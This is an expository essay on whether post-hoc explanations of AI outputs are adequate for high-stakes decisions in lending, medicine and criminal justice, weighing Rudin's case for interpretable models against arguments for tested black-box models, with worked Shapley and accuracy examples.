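# Whether After-the-Fact Explanations of AI Outputs Are Enough for High-Stakes Decisions

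## What an after-the-fact explanation is, and what a high-stakes decision needs from it

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output, produced after the output by a method separate from the model's own calculation. Lenders, hospitals and courts consult models whose workings the people affected cannot follow. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) notes that post-hoc explanations are currently the most prominent way to give those people reasons. People still dispute whether these reasons are enough to act on when an error can damage someone's health or take away their liberty or livelihood.

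Suppose a loan officer enters an applicant's income, existing debt and payment history into a credit-scoring program. The screen shows a refusal beside a bar chart of reasons, with a long bar for income, a short one for late payments and none for debt. She can confirm the refusal or overrule it. The credit model produced only the refusal. A second program then drew the chart by running the model on altered versions of the application and recording how the output changed, so the chart is not a direct view of the model's calculation, although it looks like one. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) stress that these are two distinct systems, and find it ironic that the usual remedy for one complex piece of software is to add another.

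The credit model is a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Sometimes this is because a vendor refuses to disclose the formula, even a simple one, but more often it is because the model is too large. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that a doctor who opened up a diagnostic neural network would find millions of numerical weights, far more than anyone can hold in mind.

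An interpretable model is designed so that people can follow its calculation. For example, a bank could score applicants on a card with a dozen lines, assigning a set number of points for each late payment and each year in a job, and refuse anyone above a fixed total. A loan officer could then check a refusal by adding up the points. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Post-hoc methods are for models that can't serve as their own explanation.

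### The main forms

Most of the explanations at issue are local, meaning that they explain a single output, such as the decision to refuse one applicant. A global explanation is meant to describe the model's behaviour as a whole. Local methods differ considerably in the information they use and the kind of explanation they produce.

The officer's bar chart is a feature attribution. The method that produces it takes the model, the applicant's data and usually a sample of other people's data for comparison, and gives each feature a number for its share of the credit for the output. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, divides the credit by a rule from game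 theory, which the next part explains.

A saliency map does the same for images. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, built an interface for diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, and one version used a common technique called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the photograph and the network's internal gradients, which measure how sensitive the score for the predicted condition is to each region. It then produces a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the prediction. The overlay doesn't show whether the patch's colour, edge or size made the difference.

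A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the standard example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A search program generates these explanations by looking for the altered application closest to the original that changes the decision. If $x_0$ is the original application and $c$ is the model's decision, the program looks for the smallest change $v$ for which $c(x_0+v)\neq c(x_0)$. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter future ones.

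To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, somebody has to decide how many dollars of income count as the same size of change as one year of employment. In practice the search is heuristic, and Günther and colleagues note that it may return a change that reverses the decision but isn't the smallest. Several counterfactuals can also be true of the same refusal. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant she needed more income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan, but withholds the fact that the model would also have approved her had she been a man.

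Retrieval of similar cases takes the new case, the model's prediction and a library of old cases with known labels, and returns the old cases that most resemble the new one. The dermatology interface showed similar images with the same label as the prediction, so if the model wrongly predicted melanoma, the user would still see real melanomas that resembled the new photograph.

The last kind of explanation is the written rationale, in which a language model gives reasons in ordinary language. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes prompts for two different ways of producing one. In the first, a question-answering model is told to copy its answer from a supplied text and add one to three sentences on why the answer follows. In the second, a language model is given the sentences and words that a feature attribution has marked as important and is told to turn them into a single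 fluent explanation. In the dermatology interface, one model made the diagnosis and a separate general-purpose model, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons for it. All three methods produce similar-looking prose, so a reader cannot tell from the text what information went into it.

### Dividing the credit between two features

The rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to split a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Let $F$ be the set of features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The credit for feature $i$ is

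$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula gives the average change in the output when $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

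Suppose the credit model estimates an applicant's probability of default using only income and existing debt. Its average output is 0.50 when neither is known, 0.70 when only this applicant's income is known, 0.40 when only her debt is known, and 0.80 when both are known. The two features can be added in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half.

| Order | Change when income appears | Change when debt appears |
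|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.30 | 0 |

The credits add up to 0.30, the difference between the starting point of 0.50 and the output of 0.80. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that among methods that add up credits in this way, only Shapley values satisfy both local accuracy and two other requirements. A missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must never fall when the model changes in a way that gives that feature a larger effect.

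Debt, however, is given an attribution of zero, although it changed the output in both orders. It lowered the estimate by 0.10 when it came first and raised it by 0.10 when it came after income, so the two effects cancelled out. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with an estimate above 0.75. Given the applicant's income alone, the average estimate is 0.70, and she would get the loan. Adding her debt raises it to 0.80, so she is refused. Every number on the chart is correct, but an officer who takes the missing bar to mean that debt played no part has misread the case.

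*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the general point that a feature that never changes $v$ always gets a Shapley value of zero, but a feature with a value of zero may still change $v$, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. The paper does not claim that such cancellation is common in practice.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give a starker case in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Their small model has two yes-or-no features, A and B. When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. When A is 0, the output is 1.5 if B is 1 and −0.5 if B is 0. For the input where both are 1, A alone therefore determines the output. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only A is known, 1.25 when only B is known, and 1 when both are known, so A gets a SHAP score of 0 and B gets 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues call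 such scores misleading. B does change the average when nothing else is known, which is the quantity SHAP measures. But a person making a decision wants to know what determined this particular output, and the scores credit B instead of A.

Treating a feature as unknown involves a further choice. Most models need a value for every feature, so leaving debt out means substituting another value. As *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes, SHAP takes replacement values from background data made up of other people's records, runs the model on the resulting mixtures and averages the outputs. The program could draw the replacement debts from everybody or only from people whose income resembles the applicant's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these the interventional and conditional versions and observes that they agree only when the features are independent. Income and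 debt rarely are, so two charts of the same refusal can differ because their makers used different versions. The paper endorses the advice that anyone who presents Shapley values should name the version.

### Accurate, convincing, right

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In an example from Martens and colleagues, an explanation of a credit refusal cites "employment stability", which the model never uses. Many loan officers would accept that explanation because unstable work is a sensible reason to doubt a borrower. Conversely, a faithful explanation may seem bizarre to an expert, who may then discard a sound output.

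The dermatology study gives a real example of plausible reasons for a wrong answer. The diagnostic model labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. The language model started from that label and matched the mole's irregularities to the textbook signs of melanoma, such as one half not matching the other. Xu and colleagues observe that such text can persuade a reader without medical training. The text does not show what led the diagnostic model to its label.

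An explanation can be more or less faithful to the model, and its fidelity may hold only for some inputs. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) contrasts introspective explanations, which report the actual mechanism, with post-hoc rationalisations, which may hold only for inputs close to the one being explained. In general, the only way to find out where a rationalisation stops holding is to test more inputs. Researchers disagree about how faithful a post-hoc method can be. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model redundant, and Günther and colleagues prove limits on what several popular methods reveal about complex models.

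Even a perfectly faithful explanation of why a model gave an output does not by itself justify the output, because justification requires grounds for thinking the output is right. Martens and colleagues express the difference as two questions an applicant might ask: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". A chart that correctly traces a refusal to the applicant's postcode answers the first question and may be the best evidence that the refusal was unjust.

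The distinction matters most when a model predicts the wrong thing. Developers cannot measure health needs directly, and Huang and Grote list health costs among the proxies that have failed to capture what they were meant to measure. A model that predicts costs might rank a patient low because little was spent on her care in the past. An explanation that cited this low spending would have complete fidelity and sound reasonable, but it would not raise the question of whether spending was the right thing to predict.

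A reason can also justify a decision without explaining why it was made. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who cites lack of budget when rejecting a proposal, though his real worry is his own position. The lack of budget is still a good reason to reject it, but a poor guide to action, since finding the money would not change his mind. Similarly, an applicant who is given a respectable reason that had no effect on the model may waste a year addressing it.

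### Four jobs

An explanation can be enough for one purpose and useless for another. *GFGE* (2026) points out that a developer, a domain expert and an affected person ask different questions about the same system, and that the suitable kind of explanation depends partly on the consequences of error. Martens and colleagues list five purposes, the first of which is to increase acceptance of the system, a doubtful goal when the output may be wrong. Four purposes matter more for high-stakes decisions: judging whether to accept a particular output, finding faults in the model, justifying the decision to others, and letting the affected person challenge it.

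The loan officer's immediate task is to judge an output. She needs appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong. Automation bias, a related term, is the habit of letting an automated cue replace one's own search for information. The opposite failure, ignoring advice that is right, also occurs. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who is baffled by a chart of twenty features, remains convinced that only income matters, and ignores a model that would have improved her lending.

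Overall accuracy is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose the officer alone decides 70 cases in 100 correctly and the model 80. If a persuasive explanation leads her to follow every output, her score rises to 80, but she accepts all 20 of the model's errors. The explanation has made her more accurate without helping her tell good advice from bad. To do that, it must make her more likely to follow the model when it is right and less likely when it is wrong. Experiments should therefore report results for these two kinds of case separately.

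Developers and auditors are responsible for finding faults, such as a model's reliance on a proxy for gender or a quirk of the training data. An explanation's plausibility is no use to them, and even a faithful explanation of one refusal is weak evidence, since the fault may appear only in other cases. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* warns that a rationalisation can fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault. Huang and Grote report that researchers disagree about how much to expect from explanations in finding faults. Some use them to catch models that do well in testing but fail in the field. Others consider them a rough check at best and would rather clean the data or detect unfamiliar inputs automatically.

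When the officer has to defend the refusal to her manager, a regulator or the applicant, she needs grounds that other people can accept. Huang and Grote divide these into epistemic grounds, which concern the model's reliability, and moral grounds, such as fairness and legitimacy. Both depend on the model's record across everyone it is applied to, and an attribution chart for one person contains almost none of that record. The officer also owes reasons for the individual case, and a faithful explanation could supply part of these, for instance by showing that the refusal rested on a ground the law forbids.

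The applicant wants contestability, the ability to challenge the decision and have it corrected. European data protection law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to contest them. Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. "Earn $5,000 more" is recourse, and giving that advice means accepting that the refusal was correct. If she already earned that much but the bank had recorded her income wrongly, the advice would not help her, and she would need to see the income figure that went into the model.

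Researchers disagree about how to meet these needs. Rudin and others would replace black-box models with interpretable ones when the stakes are high. A second group would keep the black box and base trust on its tested performance. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations as a partial aid, useful to clinicians even when they only approximate the model. Other proposals add information from outside the model. Some add domain evidence, such as clinical studies or comparable cases that bear on whether the output is correct. Others add context about people, through either an institutional explanation, which describes who designed, tested and deployed the system and why they deserve trust, or social transparency, which gives the user a record of who acted on the system's earlier outputs, what they did, when and why.

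## The case for using interpretable models instead

The best-known argument against relying on post-hoc explanations comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the following year. She treats an explanation as a second model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour, and reasons as follows:

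1. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box, and nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. The user does not know which inputs those are, so she can trust neither the explanation nor the black box behind it.
4. Developers can usually build an interpretable model that is just as accurate. Rudin had worked on many applications in health care, criminal justice and finance and had yet to meet a high-stakes one that needed a black box.

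### From "wrong somewhere" to "unfit for use"

The claim that explanations must be wrong fits a short decision tree trained to imitate a credit model. It doesn't fit a statement that the bank would have approved a particular applicant if their income had been $5,000 higher, which anyone with access to the model can confirm by running it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that such statements, called counterfactuals, can be true of a model but give only a partial view that doesn't carry over to other cases. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere or leave something out.

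Rudin also objects that explanations leave out information. She shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Counterfactual explanations, she argues, omit how hard a change would be for the applicant. Some people can save money more easily than they can find a better-paid job, while others would find the job easier, and the bank doesn't know which is true of a given applicant.

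Rudin supposes that an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and she concludes that the user cannot trust any of them. The error rate alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Doctors act on blood tests with known error rates, and whether that is reasonable depends on how often the test is wrong, how much harm an error does and whether anyone can catch it. Some of the errors in Rudin's example are easy to catch. If a bank uses a decision tree to imitate and explain its credit model, it can withhold the explanation whenever the tree approves someone the model refused.

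An explanation model can give the same outputs as the original model for different reasons, and comparing the outputs will not reveal this error. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both features are correlated with race in her datasets, so an explanation model could imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested because he is black. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the explanation describes how the original model makes its predictions, and this part of her argument holds up.

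The harm a false reason does depends on who receives it. An engineer looking for faults can treat it as a clue and test it, but a judge who reads it in court has no chance to do so. Rudin acknowledges that explanations can help find faults when she discusses a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

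### COMPAS, a secret risk score

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a program that turns a 137-item questionnaire about a defendant or prisoner into scores from 1 to 10 for risks such as rearrest or misconduct in prison. Hundreds of US jurisdictions use it (Severson, 2026, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*). The vendor, equivant (formerly Northpointe), has published which variables enter each score but keeps their weights secret. This secrecy, rather than complexity, makes COMPAS a black box. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be an interpretable model if the company disclosed it.

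She argues that long questionnaires invite typing errors. If people enter 1% of answers wrongly, the chance of at least one error in 130 answers is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. But the vendor, equivant, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items record a person's needs and that the risk score has "six inputs only". Some of those inputs are totals of several answers, however, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, put the violence score at up to 26 items. At the same assumed error rate, about 23% of violence scores would include a wrong answer, though many of the errors might barely change the score.

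A prisoner who finds an error in his risk assessment can't tell whether it changed his score. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes such a case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner without a disciplinary infraction in ten years, was denied parole by a board that cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He found that an evaluator had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues. To see whether this had affected his score, he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One had the same answers except for question 19. Another had his "yes" changed to "no" on reassessment, and his score fell from 8 to 1. Rodríguez complained, but the prison never corrected his score. The board released him at his next hearing despite the score.

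With the formula, Rodríguez could have worked out the effect of question 19 in minutes. A counterfactual explanation would also have told him what he learned from the other prisoners' forms. His case is therefore strong evidence against secrecy but much weaker evidence against post-hoc explanations. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) acknowledge that errors also occur in transparent scores, and that one such error contributed to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail.

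The same paper gives a real example of an explanation with the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that being African-American raised a person's score even after accounting for criminal history. The formula assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score, as does the equation in the vendor's guide. When Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores against age, the lowest score at each age fell steeply among the young and then levelled off. Modelling age incorrectly can make part of its effect look like an effect of race, so they argue that ProPublica's conclusion does not follow. They cannot prove that COMPAS ignores race, since only the vendor can check. The vendor replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description for practitioners.

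### A rule list that does a comparable job

Rudin sets COMPAS beside a model that a program called CORELS found in the Broward County data. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, for anyone with more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
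4. For everyone else, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences falls under the second rule, and he can check the prediction himself. CORELS searches for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. At $\lambda=0.01$, adding a rule is justified only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking them individually, and it found the optimal list for the Florida data in under a minute.

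On those data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, likewise found that a linear formula with two features nearly equalled COMPAS. equivant objected that they had probably developed and tested the formula on the same sample, which would overstate its accuracy. Even so, matching COMPAS is a low standard, because a readable model that does so is still wrong about roughly one person in three. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* puts COMPAS's accuracy in that study at 65%, against 62% for online volunteers who read short descriptions of the defendants.

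Rudin and colleagues value the rule list because people can see what it does and criticise it, though they do not recommend that courts use it. For instance, it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and a defence lawyer would notice this at once. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after COMPAS rated him high risk. He argued that the program had scored him as riskier because he was male, but he could not find out how it weighted sex.

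A judge also needs to know which facts a score leaves out. COMPAS's prediction of rearrest doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who can see the model's rules knows which facts she still has to weigh herself.

The case for interpretable models assumes that people understand the models' rules. Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but does not guarantee it. A decision tree with thousands of branches is transparent, but nobody can understand it. A short linear formula doesn't help if its inputs are numbers that another program has extracted from an image. Even small trees mislead people. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which users who were asked for the most important feature tended to pick the one at the top of the tree, which is not always the most important.

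When an interpretable model is too large to take in, Rudin suggests showing each person only the part that applies to her. A bank might have hundreds of grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades", but an applicant who meets one of them needs to see only that one. Like a post-hoc explanation, this extract is produced in a separate step after the decision, but Sokol and Vogt observe that it is sure to be truthful because it comes directly from the model's structure.

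### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Many researchers assume that a model people can follow will predict less well. Rudin calls it a myth that this must be so, and her main theoretical reason is the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term in 2001 for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. As *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) explains, it comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, and it evokes equally plausible accounts with no evidence to favour one. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model in a class $\mathcal F$, the Rashomon set is

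$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

In words, it contains every model whose error exceeds the best by no more than a small margin $\varepsilon$.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a large set of models that perform about equally well should contain a simple one. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, and one defaults while the other repays. No model can get both right. When outcomes are this noisy, a complex model that fits chance patterns in old data does worse on new applicants, so developers must use simpler models. A larger share of those simpler models perform about equally well. Complex functions also tend to have simpler neighbours that give nearly the same predictions, just as a slightly wavy curve lies close to a straight line. If the set is large enough to include a good complex model's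 neighbours, it probably includes a simple model.

When many models are about equally accurate (a large Rashomon set), a simple one is likely, but not certain, to be among them, and someone still has to find it. *Systemizing Multiplicity* distinguishes uncertainty that no one can remove from uncertainty due to limited data, which better data and algorithms can reduce. Where limited data account for much of the Rashomon set, the set could shrink as lenders and hospitals collect more data, and complex models could gain an advantage.

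The evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as income or number of prior offences. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported in a reply to Breiman that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. In 2018, FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that black boxes performed no better on the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by using models it could read, which helped it find mistakes in the data.

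Rudin took part in much of this work and selected the rest, but a paper by other researchers, *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), also concludes that high accuracy on tabular data need not come at the expense of interpretability. However, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, cite work in which limits on a model's size or form reduced its accuracy. The sensible response is to build both kinds of model and compare them. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stricter proposal would ban the black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model did equally well.

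The Rashomon effect also creates a difficulty for interpretable models. Two scorecards may be equally accurate overall but lead to different people being refused. Rudin welcomes this choice because experts can pick the card that makes most sense to them, but *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that researchers have barely explored which of the good models to show users. An applicant may understand why she was refused under one card and still object that she would have been approved under an equally good one.

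### Images, text and large language models

Rudin's theory gives no assurance that simple models can match complex ones on most image and language tasks. Her 2025 paper says that complex neural networks dominate both fields and attributes this to the lack of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a sufficiently powerful model can be right almost every time, and there may be no simple model that comes close. But an image task can still be noisy if the outcome is uncertain, as when a model predicts from a scan whether a patient will be alive in five years.

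For images, Rudin favours networks that classify by comparison. One such network, trained to identify birds, learns typical parts of each species, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It then scores a new photograph by how closely its parts resemble the stored ones. The network actually computes its answer from these comparisons, and Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the ordinary networks her colleagues adapted to build such models. But the network also learns its own measure of resemblance, so a user can see that it matched two heads but not whether colour, shape or texture made them similar.

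Large language models have no readable equivalent. Nobody can write a short list of rules for summarising medical records, for example, so Rudin's claim can't mean that interpretable models should replace language models in general, but it can still apply to particular decisions. If a bank asks a language model to rate credit applicants from their income, debts and payment history, the task is noisy prediction from a table, and the bank should test whether a scorecard does as well.

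When the facts are in free text, a language model could extract them and an interpretable model could then score them. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* describes a related approach, in which complex models supply useful features to simpler ones. If the language model extracted "two previous heart attacks" from a patient's notes, a doctor could check the notes and add up the points herself, even though she could not follow how the model found that fact.

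### Whether people use readable models better

An interpretable model can lead to better decisions than a more accurate black box if doctors follow its advice more often. The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler medical models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate advice puts patients at risk. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard answer that the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with the advice, and that experts often reject advice from systems they find opaque. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases, a black box in 90% and an interpretable model in 86%. If she follows the black box half the time, regardless of whether it is right, she will be right in 82.5% of cases. If she follows the interpretable model nine times in ten, she will be right in 84.9%.

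With these invented numbers, a doctor could reasonably prefer the less accurate model, but this assumes she would follow it more often than the more accurate one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard support that assumption with studies of people's aversion to algorithms, not with a trial comparing the two kinds of system in a clinic. They also note that some pathologists want a system only to point out suspicious regions, which the pathologists will then judge for themselves. For that purpose, knowing why the system picked a region may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

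In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better use of a model they can read. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on estimating New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

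People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's predictions. The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. The formula showed that figure on the screen, yet in the first two experiments people who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction.

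Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. The participants were lay people using one simple model, and a doctor or loan officer might notice more.

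The formula helped the researchers themselves design the odd apartment, because its coefficients showed them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this kind of detailed check would have been much harder with a black box.

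## The case for keeping black-box models: tested performance and partial explanations

Even Rudin's stricter proposal would ban a black box only where an interpretable model did equally well. That would still leave black boxes in use for many scans and most free text, and a doctor who uses one needs grounds for acting on its output. Some writers, most of them writing about medicine, think tested performance provides those grounds and post-hoc explanations add little or do harm. Hatherley and colleagues, however, think even approximate explanations help.

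### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Alex John London, who opposes a blanket preference for simpler medical models, argued from such cases in 2019 that medicine does not require a treatment to be explained before it is used. Doctors rely on these drugs because experience and trials show that they help. London argued that researchers should likewise test a diagnostic model on the exact task it will perform, and that doctors should use it only for that task.

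Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. A drug trial shows that a drug causes an improvement, whereas an accuracy test shows that a model's outputs matched the right answers in one set of data. Grote (2023) finds "stark discontinuities" in how far the two kinds of result carry over to new settings. A drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, for example, but a hospital that buys a new scanner changes the model's input.

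Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only specialists may operate x-ray machines, because the operator has to understand the machine well enough to control the ways it can fail.

London's proposals partly address this objection. He asks for tests on data from varied settings, trials against standard care, and further checks after deployment. But Babic, Gerke and colleagues noted in *Science* in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI-based medical devices as equivalent to products already on sale, usually without requiring a clinical trial.

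Testing can miss problems like the one in a case London discusses, where a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia. The network ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved them. The developers instead chose a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and change. London replies that the network had correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed care.

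He is right about the prediction, but someone has to notice the mismatch. The network would have scored well in a test on past patients, since the asthmatics in the records did survive. A trial that let it decide admissions might have exposed the danger, but only by putting asthmatics at risk. If people can read a model, they can see the odd weight before any patient depends on it.

### Trusting a reliable process

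*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) supports the argument from performance with a theory called computational reliabilism. The theory holds that people have good grounds for believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In the paper's example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the program is reliable, even though none of them can follow the calculation.

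A run of correct results is not enough to make a process reliable, because it could be luck. Let $T$ mean that the next set of results is trustworthy, $R$ that a reliable process produced it, and $L$ that the process is unreliable and was right the first time by luck. The theory asserts that

$$P(T\mid R)>P(T\mid L)$$

The difficulty is to tell $R$ from $L$, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for doing so:

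- Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check whether a result reflects the core of the model or an artefact of a poor simplification.
- They look at the record of successful and failed implementations.
- Experts judge whether the program makes sense in their field.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) illustrates the role of experts with a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might pass an accuracy test but would still be unreliable on this theory, because expert knowledge suggests that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

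Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot do this. Suppose a second program draws a heat map to explain a network that detects skin cancer. The heat map may look appealing, but the doctor needs a reason to believe that it shows how the network works. The second program is opaque too, so she would need a third to explain it, and so on.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because if reliabilism lets the doctor trust an opaque network for its test record, it should also let her trust an opaque explainer with a good record of its own. Developers can test a heat map, for example, by covering the regions it marks as important and checking whether the network's output changes. Durán and Jongsma partly allow for this, since they accept transparency as a further sign of reliability.

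They do not claim that a trustworthy result determines what a doctor should do. If a program detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will think it safer to give antibiotics at once, while others will think it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The two groups can agree about the risk and the program but disagree about which harm to risk, and explaining how the program works would not settle that disagreement.

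Durán and Jongsma (2021) add in *Response to our reviewers* that trust comes in degrees and that doctors must be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. This is hard when the output conflicts with the doctor's own findings, because she can learn from the test record how often the model is right, but not whether it is wrong about this patient.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 patients, a tenth of whom belong to a group that was rare in its training data.

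| | Patients | Model right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 900 | 840 | 93.3% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A doctor who is right in 80% of cases in both groups has reason to follow the model in the larger group and her own judgement in the smaller one. She would be right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, more than either she or the model would be alone. If she knew only the model's overall accuracy of 90%, she would follow the model in both groups and make 40 mistakes in the smaller group instead of 20.

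An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors are false alarms and how many are missed cases. Suppose one person in a hundred has a disease, and the model is right for 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people, it will flag 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not. Only 9 of its 108 warnings, about 8%, are correct.

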